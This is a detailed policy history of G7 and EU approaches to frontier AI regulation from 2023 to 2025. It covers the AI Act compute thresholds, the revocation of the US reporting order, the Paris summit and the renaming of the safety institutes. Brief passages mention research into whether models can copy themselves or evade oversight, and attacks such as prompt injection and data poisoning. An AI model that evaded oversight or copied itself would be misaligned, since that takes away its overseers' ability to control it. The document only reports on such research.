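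Republicans thought this stretched the Defense Production Act. "What does this have to do with defense production?" a representative from South Carolina asked at a US House of Representatives hearing. The lawmaker called the reporting duty executive overreach and, "quite frankly, illegal", citing a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Critics argued that the law was meant for wars and emergencies, and that the new powers had no natural end because AI would never go away. The Act does explicitly allow the government to collect information for studies of industry, but that provision justifies a single survey better than quarterly reports with no end date. No court settled whether the reporting duty was legal.

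The order's greater weakness was political. An executive order has the force of law but is not a statute, and a president may revoke one from any earlier administration, as the Congressional Research Service told Congress in December 2023. Congress could have put the reporting duty in a statute, which only another act of Congress could have repealed, but it did not. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Changing the AI Act, by contrast, requires a proposal from the Commission and the approval of both Parliament and the member governments.

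### One model, two thresholds

The American line was ten times higher than the European one. To see what difference this made, take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Training compute is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The authors of training studies commonly use this formula, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

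Meta's model had 405 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

which matches Meta's own figure. The result is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one.

If both sets of rules had fully applied, the EU would have required Meta to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Meta would also have had to provide the documents required of every supplier. Publishing the weights, as Meta did, would not have exempted it from these duties. In the United States, Meta would not have had to report this model to the government. It would have had to report only if it was planning a model above 10²⁶ operations or owned a large enough computing cluster. The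 comparison is partly hypothetical, since Meta released the model nine days before the AI Act entered into force and a year before the Act's rules on models applied.

The two texts also differ on what to count. EU law includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its tasks, while the American order left this open (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). The difference does not matter for Llama, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case known to Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Even 14% would bring Llama only to about 4.3 × 10²⁵.

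The American compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was ten times the EU's. Compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to close that gap in about 20 months. The EU's threshold covered the leading models of 2024. The American threshold was set for their successors, and probably no company had released a model above it by the end of that year.

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend training compute as a first filter. Companies can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and small firms that cannot afford large training runs avoid the regulatory burden. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for danger and want regulators to decide on precautions by testing what a model can do.

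A weakness in the EU's compute threshold appeared almost at once, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet it did as well as Meta's model or better on many tests. The threshold does not cover such a model automatically, though the Commission can designate it individually.

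### The quarrel inside Europe

The EU's rules for large AI models remained uncertain until December 2023. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, and negotiators had earlier agreed on tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, circulated a paper that rejected both the binding duties and the tiers.

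Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a short paper that makes two main arguments. The first is that the danger comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications such as hiring tools and medical devices, not the underlying model. The second is that Europe needed rules that let "European players" emerge in a global race, and that "un-tested norms" for foundation models (large models that others build on) would make that harder.

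They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules. The compulsory part was a model card that each developer would publish, describing the model's purpose, limits, tests for bias and red-teaming. A new body could check the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could consider sanctions later if developers kept breaking the transparency rules and did not correct themselves.

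The governments of the three EU members suggested that the codes could follow the principles of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had published less than three weeks before. They cited those principles as a reason to weaken the EU's own law.

Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were building foundation models, had the most to gain from avoiding the rules and lobbied against them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so its motives are harder to trace to one firm.

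An earlier proposal would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. France, Germany and Italy objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less, The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports. This objection is hard to reconcile with their other argument, because it assumes that safety rules help companies win business. The two are consistent if the governments thought light rules for everyone would give European firms a good reputation without the burden of strict rules.

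Rinke, reporting on the paper for Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, wrote that the agreement should speed up the talks. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, it looked in Brussels more like a U-turn that made compromise less likely. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said three days earlier that leaving the details to a later body might solve the dispute, but that he did not want this.

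Researchers sent the German government a letter of protest on 28 November. The next day Agnès Callamard, head of Amnesty International, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy and accused France, Germany and Italy of giving in to the tech industry (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023).

For the dangers that governments had just listed at Bletchley, the case for rules on the model itself was stronger than the case for rules on its applications. Rules on applications have some merit, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a model, and a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a video game. But a hospital that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training or repair it. If users can readily get instructions for making a nerve agent from a model, one developer can fix the fault far more easily than a thousand customers can. The weights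 can also be stolen before the model has any application.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Parliament got binding duties in two tiers, with fines for model suppliers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, while the three governments got a lighter regime for openly released models and codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance. The threshold also helped the three governments, because for the moment the strictest rules would fall on Mistral's American rivals. By the formula above, a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first release, would reach 10²⁵ operations only after training on some 240 trillion tokens, about 15 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

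President Macron still complained within days that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France nevertheless joined the other 26 governments in approving the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because the case for protecting a European champion had also served the interests of an American company.

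### Britain, Canada and Japan

The UK government under Rishi Sunak had decided against a new law well before it hosted the Bletchley summit. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) lists the existing regulators that were to apply them, including those for data protection, competition, finance and workplace safety. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would thus answer to the financial regulator that already oversaw it.

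The principles were not binding. The law firm Wiggin noted that ministers might later oblige regulators to take them into account, but proposed no legislation for the time being. This left a gap for frontier models, because a company that trains one belongs to no particular sector. Britain's AI Safety Institute could test a model only if the developer let it. In its February 2024 consultation response, the UK government called the approach "pro-innovation and pro-safety" and acknowledged "autonomy risks", but kept the same plan. The Labour government that took office in July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by December.

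Canada had proposed an AI law earlier than any other member except the EU. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies with "high-impact" systems would have had to identify, reduce and monitor the risks of harm and biased results, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics disliked this and the choice of enforcer, a commissioner inside the ministry responsible for promoting the industry.

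ChatGPT appeared five months after Canada introduced its AI bill. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. Meanwhile the government asked companies to sign a voluntary code on generative AI. The bill was still in committee in December 2024, and parliament never passed it. Despite starting early, Canada had no AI law when its G7 presidency began in January 2025.

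Of the G7 members, Japan kept its domestic policy closest to what it had negotiated abroad. In April 2024 two ministries merged several older documents into the AI Guidelines for Business, which address developers, providers and companies that use AI. The ten principles include fair competition and innovation as well as safety, fairness and privacy. For advanced systems, the guidelines refer to the Hiroshima principles. The guidelines carry no fines, although ordinary laws on privacy, copyright and product liability still apply. Copyright law also helped make Japan attractive to developers, because a 2018 amendment lets them train on protected works in most cases. By the end of 2024 a government council was discussing whether Japan needed an AI law.

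### The rules in December 2024

The AI Act was the strictest law on paper, but none of its duties yet applied to companies in December 2024. The United States was the only G7 member that already required frontier developers to report on their models. American developers had been answering the Commerce Department's questions since January, under an order that would remain in force for only a few more weeks.

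| Member | Main instrument | Legal force | Scope | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | AI Act | Binding law; first duties due in February 2025 | AI systems according to use, and general-purpose models | EU AI Office for models; mostly national authorities for other systems |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 | Binding, but revocable by the president | Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters | Commerce Department |
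| United Kingdom | White paper of 2023 | Guidance | Five principles for all sectors | Existing regulators, under their existing powers |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill, not yet law | "High-impact" systems; general-purpose systems under proposed amendments | Innovation minister and a new commissioner, if passed |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Voluntary | Developers, providers and business users | None |

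## January and February 2025: the new US policy and the Paris summit

The American reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's executive orders. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI that the other five G7 members and the EU accepted. The G7 governments had disagreed about AI before, but since 2023 they had always found summit wording all of them could sign.

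### Two orders in four days

According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated edition of the relevant US law, Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January. Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January and refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Accounts of the change often wrongly attribute the revocation to the later order. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* does this, as did Trump in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order in which he called Biden's policy an attempt "to paralyze this industry".

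After the revocation, frontier developers no longer had to report to the Commerce Department, and the proposed rule on quarterly reports no longer had an order to implement. Voluntary arrangements stayed in place, including the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024.

The rest of Biden's programme did not lapse automatically. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three of Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and grant "all available exemptions" if this took time. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

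The order stated the new policy in one sentence, which said the United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "risk" does not appear in the order, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order. It put no duties on companies. It mainly called for an action plan within 180 days, so the American delegation went to Paris with a goal and a list of things to undo, but without a detailed policy on frontier models.

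Trump moved first against Biden's restrictions on AI. He left Biden's order of 14 January on building AI infrastructure in force until July, when he replaced it with one of his own.

### From safety to action in Paris

France hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its name, so the new title was a smaller break with the past than it might seem. The organisers, including President Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot, wanted a broader agenda with concrete projects, and chose five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance. They also hoped to attract more AI investment to Europe, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

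The governments' Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy and ethical systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. The second priority includes "safe" and "secure" in a long list of adjectives.

The Paris statement did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. In it, governments praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised more work on transparency and on risks to information integrity, but did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The statement also did not include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by this summit.

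Governments could draw on new evidence if they wanted a stronger text, because the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio led it. It covered malicious use and loss of control at length.

Press counts of the signatories vary. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64, including the Vatican. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan all signed, as did China. China had accepted the much blunter warning at Bletchley, so its presence in Paris does not explain why the warning disappeared, though France may have made some of the text vaguer to get so many signatures.

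Bengio said afterwards that the summit had missed an opportunity to deal realistically with the risks of frontier models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity, and wanted the next summit to give more time to security risks and economic disruption. The organisers replied that safety remained on the programme, as one subject among several, and that a summit about AI had to cover more than its dangers. France could also point to INESIA, the AI evaluation institute it had announced on 31 January. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the agenda but a poor defence of the statement, which could have included a sentence on catastrophic risk and still had plenty of room for jobs and energy.

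### Vance's five arguments

JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European caution. Although Vance rejected the safety agenda, he kept much of the security agenda, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities.

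Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He credited open regulation for American investment, and expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028. He also warned that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from incumbents, who may want protection from competitors.

That suspicion is reasonable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in May 2023 to license the most powerful models. A licence would have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a start-up. But large companies have also fought specific rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California safety bill for the most expensive models. The compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act also spared small developers from the strictest duties. American spending on AI grew rapidly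 during the fifteen months Biden's order was in force. This does not prove that the order was harmless, but its duties evidently did not paralyse the industry.

Vance complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept". He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, policed "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs.

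The first charge is overstated. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, and the largest ones to assess wider risks such as disinformation, but it does not make a false opinion illegal. A cautious platform might still delete lawful posts. The complaint about costs is better supported, since some American sites did block European visitors when the GDPR took effect in 2018, though the best-known cases, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, were not small firms. Neither law was written for frontier models, so the faults of these laws are weak evidence against testing such models.

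European leaders accepted part of the criticism. Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI had to be safe but that Europe must make its rules easier, as AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported. In the closing address, which Macron gave after Vance had left, he also favoured cutting red tape but defended regulation as necessary for trust, according to the German broadcaster DW.

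Vance promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. He mocked image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Google's Gemini did produce pictures of this kind in February 2024, but no law had required them, and Google stopped the tool from generating people within days and apologised. The example is therefore better evidence of a company's bad design choice than of harm from safety regulation. His promise also contains some tension, because a government that wants to remove ideological bias from AI must decide which answers are biased.

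Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings" and that he expected it to raise productivity and wages. He said that most immediate uses would supplement people's work, and guaranteed American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. Executive Order 14179, signed 19 days earlier, does not mention workers or jobs. Vance was more confident than the economic evidence warranted. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that roughly half of these could benefit while the other half might see lower demand for labour.

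**Authoritarian suppliers.** Vance compared cheap AI from authoritarian countries to subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He warned that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was clearly referring to China, where DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, R1, on 20 January. China's representative in Paris offered to cooperate with other countries on AI security, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention’* (2025).

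The comparison with 5G fits an online service, which sends users' data to the supplier. It fits DeepSeek's downloadable weights less well, because a European company can run them on its own computers without sending anything to China. Hidden flaws in the model would still be a danger. The argument also gave Europeans a reason to worry about American suppliers. Vance wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he warned allies in the same speech not to regulate the companies that would sell them.

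### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. Vance's speech is the best available guide to its reasons, but he did not name any sentence he disliked. The United States may have objected to the passages on inclusivity, sustainability and international governance, which fit poorly with his programme, and China's signature may also have been a factor, but these are inferences. The statement imposed no rules on American companies.

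The speech came too late to shape the statement. On 4 February, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) had already proposed that EU governments approve it in writing. Three days later, the Council circulated the text as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with only "a minor update in the title". By the time the US and UK rejected the text, other governments had been preparing to adopt it for about a week.

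Britain's explanation for not signing was almost the opposite of the argument in Vance's speech. A government spokesperson agreed with much of the declaration but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on opportunity and security, and denied following the United States.

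The British description of the statement is accurate on national security, because the statement left out the weapons and cyber risks that the UK had put at the centre of its own summit. The complaint about governance is also true, since a promise to reinforce cooperation does not settle who should do what, but Britain had written and signed texts with the same weakness at Bletchley and Seoul.

It is harder to explain why these omissions justified a refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain could have signed the declaration and published a separate statement on security. It signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it had no general objection to the French process. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*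 (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised the decision the same day.

The refusal would be easier to explain as an attempt to stay close to the new US administration, but the evidence for that is mostly the timing. In a letter of 24 July to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated the government's two objections almost word for word and said that Britain still intended to legislate on AI. The government's actions in the days after the summit also fit a real concern with security.

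### Europe's own turn to investment

Two days before Vance spoke, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the coming years. Most of it was private or foreign money, including up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. Macron compared the total to Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project Trump had presented in January. Both were planned investments, and they were similar per person, at roughly €1,600 in France and $1,500 in the United States. France's selling point was its nuclear electricity, which Macron advertised with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's call to drill for oil, Dayton Daily News reported.

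On 11 February von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission aimed to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund to build four "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. InvestAI addressed a shortage of computing power that lighter regulation could not fix, though the money alone would not give Europe a frontier developer.

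The same day, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025, which listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed this law in 2022 to help people sue when AI harmed them. Suppose a company's hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant. In an ordinary lawsuit based on fault, the applicant must show that the company did something wrong and that this caused the rejection, which is difficult without access to the system. The directive would have:

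- let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems
- allowed courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harmful output

The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on it, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. People harmed by defective software could still seek compensation under the EU's revised product liability law, which member countries must apply from December 2026. That law covers injury and property damage, but generally not discrimination like that in the hiring example.

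Vance's speech cannot have caused a decision that the Commission adopted on the same day. Earlier American pressure might have contributed, but the Commission had its own reasons for wanting simpler rules, and France, Germany and Italy had been making a similar case since 2023. Europe was increasing investment and dropping a proposed law, but it had not yet loosened the rules it had passed. The AI Act's first bans had started to apply on 2 February.

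### New names for the British and American institutes

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the summit. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with the release's announcement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

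The original plan included testing for bias. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT, the UK's technology department, listed four areas for early tests: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The second area included discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. Kyle's revision removed bias from this area, and a new team would study criminal uses such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department would deal with bias.

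The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control after its change of name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In November 2026 the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, including whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. It had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. It also studied AI's influence on people's views, so it had not dropped social questions entirely.

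The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had published only voluntary guidance, not binding standards.

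Under Biden, the institute's mission had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Lutnick's list kept national security but dropped individual rights. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and compare American systems with those of adversaries. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which might include rules written by other members of the international network of safety institutes that it had chaired.

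| Subject | UK institute from February 2025 | US centre from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | Moved to other programmes | Not listed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Added | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Tests models from any country | Tests adversaries' models for hidden functions and foreign influence |
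| Foreign regulation | No role | Opposes rules it considers burdensome |

Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the renaming of the US institute as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's "core mission" continuing under a new name. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and so had no obvious reason to play down a retreat. Both readings can be right, because the government changed the purpose of the testing without ending it.

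CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. More of the leading American developers had now agreed to government tests than under Biden, although none had to report to the government as Biden's order had required.

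Access to models did not guarantee that the public would learn much about them. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

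## March 2025 to February 2026: joint statements about growth and adoption

Four months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, all seven G7 leaders and the EU agreed on a text about AI that dealt mostly with adoption. Canada, the host, focused on helping public bodies and small firms use AI, and left aside the question of who should test frontier models. The members continued to focus on adoption for the rest of the year and had little trouble agreeing on it.

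The G7 leaders met at Kananaskis from 15 to 17 June 2025. They did not approve a general communiqué, but on the last day Canada announced six joint statements on subjects including wildfires and quantum computing, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025). The Italian research institute IAI (2025) calls Canada's presidency a "digital exception" because members agreed on technology while trade and foreign policy divided them.

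### What the leaders promised at Kananaskis

The G7 leaders' statement, "AI for Prosperity", comes with an annex called the AI Adoption Roadmap. These are the main commitments in the two texts:

| Field | Commitment | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | A "GovAI Grand Challenge", with workshops on what keeps officials from using AI | Canada |
| Public services | A G7 AI Network to share software and plan how to extend successful projects | All members |
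| Public services | Exploring "strategic investments", for example in large language models | Ministers |
| Small firms | Continued funding for adoption programmes, including access to computing power | All members |
| Small firms | A blueprint with policy ideas and case studies | All members, with the OECD |
| Small firms | Exchanges of students and skilled workers | All members |
| Small firms | A toolkit for firms that deploy AI, and publicity for the Hiroshima reporting framework | All members |
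| Workers | A voluntary collection of good practices, under the labour plan of 2024 | All members |
| Energy | A work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025 | Ministers |
| Developing countries | Better coordination of existing aid projects on AI | All members; "interested" ones would strengthen a funders' group |

For example, a joinery firm with 15 employees might want to use AI to prepare quotes. Under the roadmap, it might read how a similar firm did this, get cheaper computing power and take on a student who knows the software. It might also learn from the toolkit not to enter customers' addresses into a public chatbot. But the leaders promised no way for the firm to find out whether anyone independent had tested the model behind the product, and they put no duties on the model's developer.

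The word "risk" appears only once in the statement, in a passage on poorer countries' concerns about "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". The danger there is largely that a country will get too little AI. Elsewhere the leaders promised to respect human rights, privacy and intellectual property, and they mentioned "negative externalities" four times. Economists use this term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. It could cover a pandemic that someone started with a chatbot's help, but the leaders linked it to a specific problem only in the passages on energy.

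The G7 leaders referred to the Seoul summit and to their AI institutes at Apulia, but a year later at Kananaskis they mentioned neither the safety summits nor the institutes.

Canada's choice is defensible because small firms are slower than large ones to adopt AI, and a government can help them without waiting for the United States and the European Union to agree on frontier models. The leaders also kept a link to the Hiroshima process, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building". They wrote that trust remained essential, especially for smaller firms that need to reassure their customers. This is the argument that safety and competitiveness complement each other, but the leaders applied it to firms that use AI and asked nothing new of the companies that build the most capable models.

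### Montréal and the blueprint for small firms

Ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December. Under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", they mostly reported that they had carried out their leaders' requests. Canada had launched the blueprint and published the toolkit, and the G7 AI Network had started work. The network was still compiling its catalogue of shareable software and had only begun to discuss how to measure whether AI in government was beneficial. Energy ministers had already met in Toronto at the end of October and agreed on the work plan for AI and energy. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 21 commitments in that plan.

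The G7 ministers wrote slightly more about risk than the leaders had. They wanted AI that "respects applicable legal frameworks, including human rights", and recognised a need to increase trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches". Like earlier G7 phrases, this wording was compatible with both the EU's AI Act and separate American rules for banks and hospitals. The ministers' only new request about advanced systems was to the OECD, which they encouraged to explore ways of making the Hiroshima reports easier for ordinary users to understand.

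The ministers' longest text on AI was the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), where SME stands for small and medium-sized enterprise. Its recommendations cover:

- broadband, and cloud computing at prices small firms can afford
- more high-quality datasets, stripped of personal details where relevant
- open models, which firms can adapt to their own needs
- training for managers and staff, and links with universities
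- finance, including ways for firms to share licences or specialists
- clear guidance on the law, in a "pro-innovation environment"

These measures are all voluntary. Ministers "see value in" investment, "encourage" businesses to train their staff, and suggest that regulators "may wish to" promote frameworks suited to small firms. The blueprint is Canada's document, written with input from the other members, who only welcomed it. Its detailed advice is therefore not a joint G7 position, unlike the ministers' statement about it.

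The blueprint statement mostly covers risks to AI users. Ministers worried that "legal and reputational risks" would put firms off AI. They also wrote that unanswered questions about these risks could lead firms to use AI "in inappropriate ways". If accountants can't find out whether they may put client files into a chatbot, some will avoid the chatbot and others will upload the files anyway. Clear guidance would help with both problems, and so serve both safety and adoption, but it would do little about a model that can help someone build a weapon.

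### Risk as a matter of security

G7 officials still wrote about the dangers of AI in 2025, but in a specialised group, the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors. Its statement on AI and cybersecurity is dated September 2025 (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025), and the British government published it on 6 October. The US Treasury and the Bank of England chair the group, according to a UK government press release on its quantum computing work.

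The experts described how criminals could use AI to write convincing phishing messages, find weaknesses in software and produce malware that changes to avoid detection. They also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting a model's training data or giving it hidden instructions (prompt injection). If many banks depend on the same AI provider, a serious incident there could spread through the financial system.

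Part of the statement goes beyond narrow security concerns to problems that can arise without an attacker. The group warned that weak human oversight could delay the response to an incident, and that poorly trained or governed models "may behave unpredictably or degrade over time". The group also linked new cybersecurity risks to the growing autonomy of AI systems, but did not discuss people losing control of a system altogether.

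The group's reading list for banks includes the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models, alongside guidance from American agencies. A body that the US Treasury co-chaired was therefore recommending European rules as reading seven months after Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. This carried little political risk because the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations" and applies only to finance. Banks also have a commercial interest in preventing fraud and outages, so American officials had less reason to think such advice would slow the industry.

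### From "safe" to "responsible"

The change of subject is visible in the phrases members chose. Those for Hiroshima and Apulia below are from the commitments that Kirton lists.

| | Hiroshima, May 2023 | Apulia, June 2024 | Kananaskis, June 2025 | Montréal, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI they wanted | "trustworthy AI" | "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" | "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" |
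| Harm | "opportunities and challenges" | "mitigating risks, including with respect to human rights" | "mitigates negative externalities" | "mitigates negative externalities" |
| Governance | "governance and interoperability" | "interoperability amongst our AI governance approaches" | No mention of AI governance | "sector-specific and risk-based approaches" |
| National security | Not in the AI commitments | Not in the AI commitments | "promotes our national security" | "promotes our economic and national security" |
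| Use by firms | Not in the AI commitments | "adoption and development of new technologies" | "productivity and competitiveness" | "widespread adoption" |

In the main joint texts on AI, "secure, responsible and trustworthy" replaced "safe, secure and trustworthy". G7 leaders had already written of promoting "responsible AI" at their Hiroshima summit in 2023, before the older phrase came into use later that year.

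The members have not said who wanted "safe" removed. The timing suggests it was the United States, whose commerce secretary had taken "safety" out of the name of the American institute two weeks before the Kananaskis summit. Canada may also have left the word out of its first draft to avoid an argument. The new adjective, "responsible", does not exclude safety, since a responsible developer would presumably make a safe product. But it describes how people behave rather than the system they build, and a company can follow every recommended procedure and still release something dangerous.

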